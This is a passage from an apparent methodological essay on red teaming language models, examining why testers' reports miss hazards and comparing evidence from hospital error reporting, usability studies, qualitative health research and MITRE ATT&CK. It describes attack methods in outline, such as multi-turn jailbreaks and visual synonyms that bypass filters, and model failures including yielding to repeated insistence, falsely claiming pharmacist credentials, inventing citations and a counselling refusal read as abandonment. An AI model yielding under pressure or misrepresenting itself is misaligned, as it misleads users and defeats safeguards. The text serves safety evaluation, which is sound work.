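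The lawyer has estimated how likely a fraudster is to invent the trick, but once one person invents it, others can copy it. The attackers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed copied one another's prompts. The visual synonyms that got past DALL-E's defences might also have seemed too contrived to report.

One core task in the laboratory trial was growing human cells, which people usually learn from an experienced colleague because it requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find it difficult, but 55% of those with only the internet succeeded. An expert with the same expectation could have dismissed a harm as unrealistic because it required this skill. However, most forecasters overestimated how well novices would do on the core tasks as a whole, so an analyst can't correct experts' realism ratings simply by lowering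 them all.

Nobody seems to have counted how often red teamers dismiss findings as unrealistic. A transcript may include a dismissed attack, but it usually won't show why the red teamer dismissed it.

### Judging a system that knows more than the tester

Ahmad and colleagues warn that judging more capable models will take more knowledge. They also expect that eliciting easily recognised harms from more robust models may take more effort. A larger share of testers' findings may then be hard to assess. If a model proposes a method that a chemist has never seen, the chemist may dismiss it when it is sound or be impressed by it when it is wrong.

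Several experts who tested Mythos Preview independently concluded that the model helped most where the user knew least. One cautioned that this impression might partly reflect how hard it is to recognise mistakes outside one's own field. A virologist who needs the model's engineering advice because they know little engineering could therefore miss its mistakes and rate it too highly.

In the protocol trial, graders could check for 18 known errors because the procedure was already in the scientific literature. Nobody can prepare such a list for a method that doesn't exist yet, so judgements about new weapons rely more on experts' general sense of what would work. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic that the model probably can't replace the rare specialists who could develop a new weapon. But the reviewers object that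 this conclusion may rest on fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemical weapons, and that expert grading takes so much time that it may become impractical as models improve.

Dividing a finding among specialists would help when an answer crosses several fields, but someone still has to judge whether the parts fit together. Experiments on harmless stand-ins provide better evidence but take time. Hong and colleagues' participants finished in August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. When neither is possible, the tester should be able to enter "can't judge" on the form, because a guess of "low" would look like evidence that the hazard is unlikely.

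### Recording realism for each case

When coding the findings, an analyst should record realism separately for each case and use the category to describe the harm. The lawyer's finding belongs under "forged legal documents" even if the bank would have called the court. In that case, the analyst keeps the category and enters "no" for whether the output would work. Another tester might later get the model to forge an eviction notice, which a frightened tenant would probably obey without checking. That case can go in the same category with a higher realism rating. If the analyst had deleted the category after the first case, the second might have seemed isolated.

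The four answers need separate fields, because averaging them can hide an obstacle that would prevent the harm. If three answers score 5 out of 5 and the fourth is 0 because the forgery would never work, the average is still 3.75. The record should also name the intended user, the alternatives used for comparison, and the basis for each answer, such as an experiment or an expert's opinion.

The assessment of realism should also include the model version and its safeguards. Ahmad and colleagues point out that early versions without safeguards don't represent the safety of the released product. A finding from such a version may be unrealistic for the public system but still matter if someone gets around the safeguards.

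This rule produces a longer list, including some hazards that may never occur. A company can't build a test for every hazard, so staff can use the realism ratings to decide which tests to build first. They should review the low ratings when a more capable model is released, since it may help the likely user carry out a plan that was previously too difficult.

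## What is lost before the analyst sees a report

The lawyer who left out the school-play forgery had seen the problem but decided it was unrealistic. Findings can also be lost for other reasons before the developer's staff compare them with existing policies. The instructions limit what a tester tries. The tester then has to notice a problem, consider it worth reporting and find time to write it up. Someone may withhold it as dangerous or confidential, and the form may have no room for it.

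In a made-up example, with invented numbers, a pharmacist holds 40 conversations with a model, notices a problem in 12 and reports five. The five findings fall into three categories. In two conversations, the model advised a patient to stop a prescribed medicine without asking a doctor, and in two others it helped someone deceive a doctor to obtain opioids. In the fifth, it recommended the usual dose of baclofen, a muscle relaxant, to a patient with severe kidney disease, for whom that dose is dangerous. A coder with no training in pharmacy later reads all 40 conversations and forms seven categories, only two of which match the pharmacist's.

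### What the instructions cover

Instructions to testers can rule out a hazard before testing starts. In an exercise published in 2021, Meta asked testers to make chatbots produce hate speech, personal attacks and profanity. In the instructions, which Feffer and colleagues reproduce in their 2026 study, Meta also told testers to disregard factual errors when marking replies. A tester who followed these instructions would have passed a polite reply that recommended a fatal dose. Messages couldn't exceed 30 words, which left little room to describe a patient's illnesses and medicines.

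An employer can narrow the scope just as much by how it divides the work. Ren and colleagues interviewed a tester at a social media platform whose team of four checked a system that writes comments under users' posts. Each member monitored a different set of keywords, and the team's discussions didn't go beyond those words. The team could easily have missed a cruel comment that contained none of them. Another tester, who worked for an outside contractor, had generated false reports of weather disasters. Managers first thought the material might attract people to the product, but later angrily ordered the team to stop. According to the tester, the managers wanted the defenders to win. Anything further attacks would have revealed is missing from both the reports and the transcripts.

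Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that instructions vary on thirteen dimensions. Some organisers accept free-form findings, while others require a fixed template. Time limits range from 30 minutes to two weeks.

To test whether such differences affect results, the researchers took the instructions from five real exercises and had a language model rewrite them for three kinds of harm (to autonomy, to the body and to mental health) at three levels of detail. This produced 45 sets of instructions. One model wrote 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five target models, including itself, making 22,500 attacks in total. Another model judged the 20,812 usable results.

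| Property of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Harm named broadly / more narrowly / with a specific case | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

All four properties predicted success. Changing the kind of harm also typically altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, close to the 1.31 for changing the model under attack. Naming a specific harm sometimes lowered the success rate. On the model GLM-5.2, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions asked only for physical harm, but 5.3% did when they asked specifically for a way to make ricin, a poison. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best on average across the five target models.

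Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms it never asked testers to look for. This argument is sound without the experiment, which supports a claim about hazard categories only indirectly. The attackers were models, whereas a pharmacist might ask about kidney disease whatever the instructions covered. The study also measured success rates rather than categories, and better instructions could triple the number of successful attacks while producing only more examples of one familiar harm. The figures for examples and definitions are weaker evidence than the other figures, because each of the five original texts either had them or didn't, and the texts differed in many other ways. The researchers kept the reporting format constant, so the experiment doesn't show what a different format would have captured.

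Many teams inherit their scope from earlier work. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who had created or reused collections of prompts for red teaming. Ten had reused existing collections, along with the original creators' definitions of harm, and the interviewers found that participants rarely questioned those definitions. Nineteen worked only with single exchanges. One of the other three explained that a model may refuse a direct request for bomb instructions but supply them over a longer conversation in which the user hides the aim. All 22 had backgrounds in computer science, and none had worked with experts from other fields on red teaming. The interviews are therefore better evidence of how technical teams define harm than of how a physician or lawyer would report it.

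These limits apply to transcripts as well. If the organiser tells the pharmacist to test only questions about adults, no transcript will contain a dangerous dose for a child. Switching from reports to transcripts therefore doesn't reveal hazards that nobody tested. To find those, the organiser would have to change the instructions or recruit someone who thinks of different questions.

### What the tester notices

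The two records begin to differ after the conversation. The pharmacist recognises the baclofen dose as dangerous but doesn't look up every article the model cites. Five of the 40 conversations contain a reference to an article that doesn't exist, and the pharmacist notices only one. The coder, who can't judge the pharmacology, searches for every title and identifies all five false references.

What a tester notices can depend on the language they use. One participant told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues about asking a model whether long phone use would affect the user's eyesight. In English, the model warned that it would inevitably ruin the user's vision and added a sarcastic remark about going blind now. In Chinese, it dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. A tester who read only one answer might report cruelty in the English or false reassurance in the Chinese, but would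 not notice that the model gave opposite advice in the two languages.

Testers also notice more when they have a particular victim in mind. When Ren and colleagues asked participants whom they were trying to protect, the answers were vague and inconsistent. Some said teenagers, some said people who easily believe others, and some said only the customers of the company's own shopping platform. A tester who thinks only of customers could overlook an answer that helps a customer harm someone else. Inexperience may also cause testers to miss hazards, since more than half of the 17 participants had been red teaming for less than a year. The interviews don't show how many hazards these testers missed, and most participants were not specialists brought in for their expertise in a field.

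### What the tester considers worth reporting

The pharmacist leaves the invented reference out of the report because "models always do this". People get used to the most common hazards, so testers who omit what seems ordinary are especially likely to omit these. A report can then include a rare error but not one that occurs every day. The pharmacist also omits a contemptuous remark about people with addictions, because it seems like a matter for an expert on discrimination. Nobody will report that kind of remark unless the exercise includes such an expert and that expert happens to get a similar reply.

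Testers leave out other findings because they aren't sure the findings count. Participants in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues described several such cases. A model might answer a request for bomb instructions with harmless nonsense. It might refuse at the start of a reply and comply later in the same reply, or fail once and behave properly when the tester repeats the prompt. One researcher working abroad couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law was different in his home country.

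People settle these questions in different ways. One participant removed 100 copyright prompts from an existing collection because the labels didn't fit his understanding of copyright. Another focused on illegal activities and considered fake news about celebrities less serious. A third was building a collection about social stigmas, and his team kept only those that looked reasonable to them and to people living in the United States. Each choice may be defensible, but an analyst who receives only the final selection can't review the rejected cases.

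Organisers sometimes explicitly leave this judgement to testers. In an exercise for security professionals, Gray Swan told them to prioritise severe vulnerabilities and decide for themselves what was worth their time, but also asked them to document less severe findings as they came across them. Recording these findings helps in building categories, because a problem that looks minor to one tester may turn out to be part of a pattern when several report it.

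### Time

Writing up a finding takes time that the tester could spend on another attack. If the pharmacist needed 15 minutes to write up each of the 12 problems, the write-ups would take three hours. That would be a large part of the ten hours for which Gray Swan's exercise paid each professional $2,000. Testers who are short of time are likely to leave out problems that appear near the end of a session and those that take long to explain. In the example, the model claims to be a licensed pharmacist during the pharmacist's last conversation, and the session ends before the pharmacist writes this up.

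The timing of the exercise can matter as much as its length. According to Ren and colleagues, companies often start red teaming when the product is finished and about to be released. Many of the testers also proposed fixes, and one described analysing the results, writing a report and sending suggestions to other departments. A tester who proposes fixes shortly before a release has a reason to concentrate on problems that colleagues can fix quickly. A hazard with no obvious remedy, such as a user's growing dependence on a chatbot, might then get less space in the report, or none. This is plausible, but the interviews don't establish that it happened.

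A longer session gives both reports and transcripts more material, but the system can store a transcript without any extra work by the tester. The work falls instead on whoever has to read the transcripts. One participant in the study by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had helped run competitions, including one that produced more than two million chats, and said it was infeasible to hire people to read them all.

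### Dangerous and confidential findings

In one conversation, the model explains how to poison someone with a common medicine without arousing suspicion. The pharmacist decides that the answer is too dangerous to include in a report that many people will read. Such caution is reasonable because, as Ahmad and colleagues point out, exposing a little-known way around a model's safeguards can speed up misuse. They recommend controlling the information, restricting access and disclosing it responsibly. But this caution also makes the most dangerous findings the most likely to be missing from the material an analyst receives.

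Red teamers can often withhold the detail and still report the category. Feffer and colleagues published a story in which a model described making ricin, but cut it off before the steps that someone could follow. They kept the full set of attacks and replies private but offered it to researchers and to safety teams at the affected companies. Readers can't check whether the recipe would work, but they know that the model produced this kind of answer. The pharmacist could similarly write "gave advice on covert poisoning, details withheld" and name someone who has the transcript.

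An expert report has an advantage here because the pharmacist can describe the poisoning answer in one sentence without repeating it, whereas a transcript contains both the answer and the prompt that produced it. An organisation that fears misuse may therefore remove the whole transcript. If it did this before the lay coder began work, the coder would derive six categories instead of seven, and the pharmacist's report would be the only record of the hazard.

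Companies also have strong incentives not to disclose red-teaming results that could damage their reputations, according to earlier research cited by Ren and colleagues. Ahmad and colleagues mention that legal and intellectual-property concerns can make using outside testers impractical. An analyst inside the company may still see confidential findings, so secrecy mainly affects outside analysts. They often can't tell whether a category is missing because testers found nothing or because the company didn't publish their findings.

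### What the form has room for

A pharmacist red teaming a model poses as a user who wants to take two sedatives together, and the model correctly advises against it. Over the next twelve messages, the pharmacist insists that a friend does this every night, and the model finally agrees that it should be fine. The report form has one box for a prompt and one for a reply. If the pharmacist pasted in only the final exchange, the analyst would see a drug error but not that the model gave in to repeated insistence. The pharmacist decides that the case doesn't fit the form and leaves it out.

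A form like this favours failures visible in a single reply. Some competitions have a similar bias in their scoring. Feffer and colleagues found one that awarded no points for attacks that exceeded a set number of turns, which gives competitors a reason to avoid long attacks. Omitting these attacks could be serious. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite an experiment in which certain models were 71% more vulnerable after a five-turn conversation in English.

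Making testers choose from a fixed list of categories can also lose information. One participant in the interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had fixed 22 categories before testing, while another had read users' conversations first and grouped them into six. The interviewers note that fixed categories can miss unexpected harms, and that categories formed afterwards depend more on the researcher's judgement. An "other" option with space for a description would help a report form capture unexpected harms. Having no template isn't necessarily better, because testers may forget to mention the model version or the messages that led up to the failure.

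### Which omissions matter

The pharmacist left seven of the 12 problems out of the report. The table gives the reason for each omission and the category that the lay coder formed from the transcript.

| Problem left out | Pharmacist's reason | Coder's additional category |
|---|---|---|
| A reported request in slightly different words | Duplicate | None |
| A misspelled brand name | Trivial | None |
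| A reference to an article that doesn't exist | Ordinary | Invented citations |
| A contemptuous remark about people with addictions | Outside the field | Demeaning language |
| A claim to be a licensed pharmacist | No time | False credentials |
| Advice on poisoning someone | Too dangerous to write down | Help with poisoning |
| A correct warning that the model later withdrew | No room on the form | Yielding to pressure |

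Leaving out the duplicate and the misspelling saves the analyst work without removing a category. Testers should do this kind of filtering, but they can mistakenly dismiss an error as trivial. If the misspelled name were the name of another medicine, a patient could take the wrong one. A duplicate is also evidence of how easily the failure recurs. The pharmacist can preserve that information by writing "same result with three wordings" instead of reporting the case three times.

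The other five omissions each remove a category. The coder finds all five, and also the two about stopping medicines and deceiving doctors, which a lay person can recognise. The coder misses the baclofen case. Looking up the drug might not help, because the model gave the usual dose and the coder would have to know that kidney disease makes that dose dangerous. The report has three categories and the coder has seven, with two in common, so together they have eight.

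The coder's longer list doesn't show that transcripts are the better source, because the example includes one problem for each reason a tester might leave something out, and most of those problems are easy for a lay person to see. If the pharmacist had found five different drug errors that looked correct to a lay reader, the report would have had five categories that the coder lacked. The length of a list also doesn't measure severity. The baclofen dose could kill a patient, whereas the model's claim to be a pharmacist might do no harm if its advice was sound.

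### Why five reports give no failure rate

An analyst who receives only the pharmacist's five findings can't calculate how often the model fails, because the number of conversations is missing. The findings could come from 5, 40 or 400 conversations, so the share of conversations with a reported failure could be 100%, 12.5% or 1.25%.

Learning that there were 40 conversations solves only part of the problem. The pharmacist noticed failures in 12 of them, or 30%. The coder finds invented references in four conversations where the pharmacist had noticed nothing wrong, which brings the total to at least 16, or 40%. The share that reaches the report is the product of three fractions:

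reported / conversations = (failures / conversations) × (noticed / failures) × (reported / noticed)

In the example:

5/40 = 16/40 × 12/16 × 5/12

If the pharmacist tests a newer model in another 40 conversations and reports only three findings, the newer model may fail less often, its mistakes may be harder to notice, or the pharmacist may have had less time to write. An analyst who has only the two reports can't tell which explanation is right, or which hazards are most common. Invented references appeared in five of the first 40 conversations, more than any other problem, but they aren't in the first report.

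Even when calculated from the complete transcripts, the 40% failure rate applies only to this pharmacist's questions. Ordinary patients ask different questions and usually aren't trying to cause a mistake. Feffer and colleagues similarly argue that nobody can interpret an attack success rate without knowing what the organisers asked the attackers to do.

The organiser can recover much of the missing information by asking on the form how many conversations the tester held, in how many they noticed a problem, and how many problems they left out for each reason. The pharmacist could answer within a couple of minutes. The analyst would then know that one finding was too dangerous to write down and another lay outside the pharmacist's field, and could ask about both. These tallies can't include problems the pharmacist never noticed. Measuring that loss requires a second record of the same events,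 which is how researchers have measured under-reporting in hospitals.

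## Evidence from fields that compare reports with direct records

A hospital can find out how many medication errors go unreported by having someone watch the staff give out medicines, then comparing the observer's notes with the incident reports for the same events. If an error appears only in the notes, the staff either didn't notice it or didn't report it. Red teaming seems to have no comparable counts from both reports and direct records, and the nearest measurements come from older fields.

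Studies in usability testing and health research instead compare the results of several analysts who worked from the same recordings or transcripts. They show how much the results depend on the analyst when everyone has the full record. Training material in computer security compares finished reports with raw data step by step, but it doesn't measure how much the results differ.

### Medication errors in hospitals

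*Drug Administration Errors in Hospital Inpatients*, a systematic review, describes observation as a method in which an observer follows the nurse, notes each dose and later compares the notes with the prescription. The observer counts an error if the nurse didn't carry out the order accurately. A reporting system can only capture errors that the person reporting knows about.

*Systematic review of medication safety assessment methods* covers 28 studies from 2000 to 2009 that compared at least two of four methods: observation, incident reports, chart review (reading patients' records) and trigger tools, which search records for clues such as an order for an antidote. Observation found the most drug-related problems and incident reports the fewest. However, *Detection of medication-related problems in hospital practice* (Manias, 2013) compared seven methods and concluded that there wasn't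 enough evidence to prefer one for routine use. The two reviews are compatible because a method can find the most problems and still be too expensive for routine use. *Intravenous Medication Administration Errors in Hospitalised Patients* also warns that staff may make fewer errors when they know they are being watched.

Hospital observers can check each dose against a prescription, and in most of the studies in the intravenous review they were trained nurses or pharmacists. The lay coder who read the pharmacist's 40 conversations had no equivalent of the prescription and no clinical training. The hospital results therefore support having an expert read the transcripts more than they support using transcripts in general. Even a trained observer can miss errors in the prescription itself. If a doctor prescribes ten times the right dose and the nurse gives exactly that, the observer counts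 no error because the nurse followed the order.

Some errors also leave no trace in the record. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors* compared the usual self-reporting at a state psychiatric hospital with a team's review of 31 patients' records, covering 1,448 patient-days. The team looked for errors in prescribing, transcribing and administering medicines, but couldn't look for dispensing errors, which someone has to catch as they happen. A red-team transcript has a similar limit when an AI agent's action has effects outside the chat.

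Losing most of the errors doesn't necessarily mean losing most of the categories. If staff report each error with probability r, and a category contains n errors, the chance that the analyst sees at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>

If staff report 5% of errors, a type of error that happened 60 times has a 95% chance of appearing in the reports at least once. One that happened ten times has a 40% chance, and one that happened twice about 10%. Under-reporting of this kind mainly removes rare categories. But the formula assumes that staff are equally likely to report every error. If they consider one type normal, as the pharmacist did with invented references, the reporting rate r is close to zero for that type, and the category can be missing however often the error occurs.

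*Medication errors with electronic prescribing (eP)*, a hospital study, compared types of error instead of counts. Researchers interviewed staff about the benefits and drawbacks of their hospital's electronic prescribing system. The staff described errors that "could" or "might" happen, and near misses by other people. The interviews produced the same types of error as a review of patients' records and took fewer resources. This is encouraging for anyone who derives categories from people's accounts. The result depends on how broad the types were, though, since two sources will match more easily on "wrong dose" than on "adult dose given to a child". The interviewers also asked open questions about a system the staff used every day, whereas a red teamer may have used the model for only a few hours.

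Red teamers probably leave out less than hospital reporting rates suggest. A nurse who reports an error may be reporting their own, and *Steps to Adapt the Medication Administration Error Survey in Highly Specialised Units* links under-reporting to fear of stigma and exclusion. External red teamers look for failures in someone else's product, so they have little reason to hide them. Company employees may have more reason, like the tester whose managers wanted the defenders to win. Hospital staff also fail to report errors they didn't notice, and because this has nothing to do with blame, that part of the evidence applies to red teamers too.

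### Usability tests

A hospital study with a single observer can't show whether a second observer would have recorded the same errors. Usability researchers have directly tested whether different observers record the same problems. In a usability test, people try to complete tasks with a website or program, and evaluators look for places where the design causes trouble. In *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John (1998) gave four evaluators the same four videotaped sessions. *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, a companion paper, specifies that the evaluators worked individually.

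Together they found 93 different problems. All four evaluators found only 20% of these, and 46% appeared on just one evaluator's list. In round numbers, 19 problems were on every list and 43 on one, which leaves 31 that two or three people found. It follows that an evaluator found between 45 and 53 problems on average, or about half the total, and that an average pair had between 24 and 35 in common. A simple measure of agreement between two lists, A and B, is:

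agreement = problems on both lists / problems on either list = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For these evaluators, the figure is roughly 36% to 48%. An analyst working alone would have missed about half of what the group found, even after watching all four tapes.

Hertzum and Jacobsen later reviewed eleven studies of three usability evaluation methods in *The evaluator effect*. In thinking-aloud tests, users describe their thoughts as they work. In heuristic evaluation, specialists inspect an interface using general design principles. In a cognitive walkthrough, they go through a task step by step and ask whether a user would know what to do. With each method, people who evaluated the same interface found markedly different problems. Both novices and experienced evaluators disagreed, and they did so about severe problems as well as cosmetic ones. MeasuringU, a usability research firm, reports in *The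 Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations* that Hertzum and Jacobsen found agreement between 5% and 65%. In *Is What You See What You Get?*, the firm puts average agreement at about 17% when little is kept the same between evaluators.

These results show that direct access to the record doesn't remove interpretation. They are closer to open coding than the kappa values from Anthropic's crowdworker study, because Anthropic's reviewers all judged the same conversations, while the usability evaluators had to find the problems themselves. An analyst who reads 40 transcripts looking for unfamiliar hazards also has to find the problems, which is the harder task.

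The four evaluators agreed more on severe usability problems. All four found 41% of them, and only 22% appeared on just one evaluator's list. It would be risky to assume that readers of attack transcripts will find severe hazards as reliably. A severe usability problem is often visible on the tape because the user gets stuck or gives up. When a model recommends a dangerous daily dose of methotrexate, the patient may thank it, and four lay readers could all miss the danger.

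The amount of agreement also depends on what counts as the same problem. Suppose one evaluator writes that users missed the search button, and another that the icons are too small. If users missed the button because its icon was too small, these could count as one problem or two. Analysts comparing hazard lists would face the same question if one list contained "false reassurance" and the other "dangerous drug advice".

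The usability results imply that a comparison of red-team reports and transcripts would need several analysts to code each type of record separately. If one person coded the reports, another coded the transcripts, and 40% of their categories matched, the mismatch in the rest could come entirely from differences between the two people. The comparison would show an effect of record type only if lists from different types of record differed more than lists from the same type.

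### Summaries and full coding in health research

Health researchers have compared traditional analysis of interviews, in which they code the whole transcript, with rapid analysis, in which they read it once and write the main points into a short template. The template resembles an expert's report in that someone has already decided what matters. *Approaches to enabling rapid evaluation of innovations in health and social care*, a literature review, found only four studies that compared rapid evaluation methods with slower ones, three of them about qualitative analysis.

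One of these studies comes from an English hospital with a new home birth service. Taylor, Henshall and colleagues (2018), in *Can rapid approaches to qualitative analysis deliver timely, valid findings*, had two teams analyse the same 21 interviews, a focus group with 12 midwives and eight documents. One team summarised the transcripts, spending about an hour on each. The other labelled all the material without knowing what the first team had found. The teams then compared their results and discussed the differences.

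The summary team produced 131 findings and the coding team 153. Including partial matches, the summaries covered 79% of the coding team's findings, and full coding covered 63% of the summary team's. If only full matches count, each team had about half of the other's findings (51% and 54%). In one partial match, both teams mentioned workload. The coding team wrote that workload and shifts made useful meetings hard to arrange, while the summary team's main point was that the hospital had no formal process for strategic decisions about the service.

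The teams agreed on reasons for the 80 findings that had no match.

| Why the other team lacked the finding | Only in the summary team's report | Only in the coding team's report |
|---|---|---|
| Missed it | 16 | 17 |
| Considered it too specific | 10 | 11 |
| Didn't report positive findings | 15 | 0 |
| Didn't infer it from what was absent from the data | 5 | 1 |
| Disagreed because of what it knew about the service | 0 | 3 |
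| Avoided it as politically difficult | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 46 | 34 |

(Elsewhere in the paper, the totals are 48 and 32.) Simple oversights were about equally common in both directions, so the coding team still missed things even though it coded every line.

The summary team had clinical backgrounds, had collected the data and knew the service, while the coding team came from outside and received transcripts without names. These differences make it hard to attribute the results to summarising or coding alone, but they make the study more relevant to red teaming, where the tester also knows things that an outside reader doesn't. For instance, the coding team concluded that regular meetings were helpful. The summary team rejected this because people had told them, outside the interviews, that the meetings weren't working as intended. The coding team also recommended moving the service in with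 the hospital's other maternity services, which the summary team knew was impossible there.

Knowing the service also led the summary team to leave out two findings about the relationships and performance of people connected with it. The team members agreed that both findings were correct, but had felt, without discussing it, that they couldn't put them in a report that many people would read. A company's own analysts already have ties like these. External red teamers start without them, but could develop them if they work with the same company for years and want it to hire them again.

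Five of the summary team's unmatched findings came from noticing what was missing. For example, the team pointed out that nobody knew what would happen if new support workers failed their training. A reader who codes only what is written is likely to miss such findings, just as they would miss the omissions behind most of the severe errors in the NOHARM test.

The summary team took 100 hours, only about a fifth less than the coding team's 126.5. Reading and sorting the material took 48 hours with summaries and 118.5 with full coding, but the summary team then spent 52 hours on interpretation and writing, while the coding team spent eight. Taylor and colleagues attribute the extra time partly to the summary team's inexperience with the method and to the care it took over wording for people it knew. The researchers judged the matches themselves, and they warn that this could have biased the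 comparison.

Gale, Wu and colleagues (2019) found closer agreement in a US Veterans Health Administration study, *Comparison of rapid vs in-depth qualitative analytic methods from a process evaluation*. They analysed interviews about a programme in which pharmacists visit doctors to improve opioid prescribing. The team summarised 30 interviews, ten with the pharmacists and 20 with doctors and other clinicians, and coded the transcripts line by line about six months later. All five themes from the summaries of the pharmacists' interviews and all six from the clinicians' matched concepts that emerged from the coding, and the team found no significant gaps. Full coding took 69 days longer, although the team didn't record the hours worked.

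This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Three of the four coders had also worked on the summaries, so they already knew those findings. The same theoretical framework had shaped the interview questions, the codebook and, indirectly, the summary template, and Gale and colleagues acknowledge that this made similar results likely. The same thing could happen in a red-team exercise if the report form and the transcript codebook used the same list of hazards. Both records would then produce the same categories, and a hazard that wasn't on the list could be missing from both.

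Gale and colleagues also expect summaries to make it harder to judge how strongly something helped or hindered the programme. This suggests that a short report may be enough to name a hazard category but not to estimate its severity, unless the tester rated severity separately.

Neither study fully reproduces the problem with expert reports. The people who wrote the summaries had complete transcripts, and Taylor and colleagues' summary team went back to the original data when necessary, which an analyst who receives only a red teamer's report can't do. The results are therefore better evidence of how much detail a careful summary preserves than of what a tester fails to notice or decides not to write.

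### Attackers' behaviour in computer security

Security analysts regularly form categories from both finished reports and raw data. MITRE, an American nonprofit, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do once they target a computer network. It sorts their behaviour into 14 tactics, which are goals such as stealing data, and many more techniques for achieving them. In its training slides, MITRE teaches analysts to find a behaviour, research it, identify the tactic, identify the technique and compare the result with other analysts' work.

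Robertson (2024), in *Mapping to ATT&CK from Raw Data*, describes how these steps differ between written reports and raw data. In a report, the behaviour may be buried in prose and details may have been left out, but the writer has often suggested what the attacker wanted. Raw data gives the analyst more detail without the need to reinterpret someone else's account, but nearly everything in it could be a behaviour, and working out the attacker's intent may take considerable expertise.

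In one of Robertson's examples, an analyst needed three pieces of outside knowledge to reach a tentative interpretation of one command. The command ran a program called "recycler.exe" on a file in the Windows recycle bin. When the analyst examined the program, its output identified it as RAR, a common tool for compressing files, although its name suggests something to do with deleted files. The command's options showed that the attacker had compressed and encrypted the file, and the file's extension showed that it was a Microsoft Visio diagram. The attacker was probably preparing to steal it, but Robertson has only moderate confidence in this and suggests checking the surrounding commands.

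The intent behind an attack is easier to find out in red teaming than in criminal cases, because the organiser can ask the tester, preferably on the day of the session. Security analysts can't normally ask a criminal what a command was for.

*Mapping to ATT&CK from Narrative Reports* (Pennington, 2020) describes biases in finished reports. Security companies wrote 92% of the reports behind the ATT&CK catalogue's examples of techniques used by known groups of attackers, the press wrote 5%, and governments wrote 3%. A security company mostly sees what its sensors can detect and what its customers experience. Some victims attract more interest or are more willing to publish. Companies may also prefer to write about a new group of attackers than about one that keeps using the same methods, partly for marketing reasons.

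Several of these biases have counterparts in red teaming. Specialists report what their field has taught them to see, much as companies report what their sensors detect. The pharmacist who left out invented references because they were so common showed something like the preference for novelty. Marketing is less of a concern with an individual physician or lawyer hired by the developer, but it could affect a firm that sells red-teaming services and publishes its most striking results. A developer also knows which experts it recruited and can add a missing speciality next time, while MITRE must rely largely on what other organisations choose to publish.

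Pennington warns that analysts add their own biases when they read the reports. People remember exciting techniques better than repetitive ones, and experienced analysts who skip straight to naming a technique tend to choose one they already know. He recommends comparing results with colleagues and using more varied sources, including the organisation's own data. This advice comes from practice, and the slides include no test of whether it makes the categories more accurate. The analysts also mostly fit behaviour into an existing catalogue, although Pennington notes that they can find new techniques and that no catalogue will ever contain them all.

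Robertson's advice on writing up results applies to hazard categories. She recommends keeping each technique next to the specific action that led the analyst to choose it, which lets other analysts check the decision. She considers a bare list of techniques in an appendix less effective. The entry for the baclofen finding would contain the category, the patient's kidney disease, the dose the model recommended and the pharmacist's explanation of why that dose was dangerous. A later analyst who disagreed with the category could change it without repeating the test.

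## Using both records and estimating what both missed

An organiser can apply Robertson's advice during the exercise by having testers link each finding to the exact messages it concerns. An analyst could then read the surrounding messages to check whether the tester understood the exchange.

Links also make long conversations easier to report. In the sedatives case, the pharmacist could mark all the messages in which the model gradually gave way, rather than fit the case into a form with room for one prompt and one reply. If the problem is a missing warning, the tester can link to the reply that should have contained it and write down what was missing.

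Linking takes little time if the testing software automates most of it. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI has given some testers specialised feedback platforms, which can display several of the model's answers side by side. A similar tool could save the selected messages with each finding. A bigger drawback is that analysts need access to the transcripts, including any that explain how to poison someone. Links also can't recover a finding that nobody reported, such as the invented references that the pharmacist considered ordinary.

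### Experts as readers of transcripts

A specialist who reads whole transcripts can find problems that the tester left out and that a lay coder wouldn't recognise. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) came close to this arrangement by having three licensed clinical psychologists independently evaluate 27 simulated counselling sessions. In these sessions, a language model wrote its own replies to clients' messages from public conversations with human counsellors.

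The study also drew on testers' accounts. Over 18 months, seven trained peer counsellors held 110 sessions with models they had prompted to use cognitive behavioural therapy, which works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. The counsellors discussed the models' behaviour in 60 focus groups, and the researchers analysed these discussions instead of the sessions. The researchers derived 41 codes from the counsellors' and psychologists' comments and merged them into 15 ethical violations under five themes. The psychologists who read the transcripts judged them but didn't do the coding, although one researcher was also a clinical psychologist.

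One of the 15 violations is "abandonment". In a simulated session, a client said they felt lonely and depressed. The model apologised, said it couldn't provide the help they needed, and suggested talking to a professional or someone they trusted. A psychologist objected that the client had been talking about rejection and the model had rejected them again. The psychologist thought the model should have given a crisis line number and compassionately explained the limits of its training. A lay coder looking for harmful content would probably have passed the reply as a responsible refusal. Another psychologist coined "deceptive empathy" for phrases such as "I understand", and it became the name of a theme.

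Iftikhar and colleagues don't separate the counsellors' findings from the psychologists', but their quotations hint at the differences. They quote only the psychologists on long replies that turned a session into a lecture and on support for a client's unhealthy beliefs. The only person they quote on gender bias is a counsellor, who noticed that the system often flagged messages about a female perpetrator but let the session continue when the perpetrator was male. Someone reading a single session couldn't have made that comparison. This evidence is weak because the researchers selected the quotations and the two groups dealt with different sessions.

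The clients in the simulated sessions had been writing to a human, so the sessions couldn't show how a client would react to the model. All three psychologists lived in one country, and the researchers don't report how far the psychologists agreed. The models were also old, ranging from GPT-3 to Claude 3. *When Support Crosses the Line* (2026), a study of mental-health support in the Chinese context, found that such violations remain common. In scenarios about competence and referral, seven open-weight models (models anyone can download) committed a violation in their first reply in 15.4% of scenarios and at some point in 61.6%, so an expert who read only first replies would have found a quarter of the failures.

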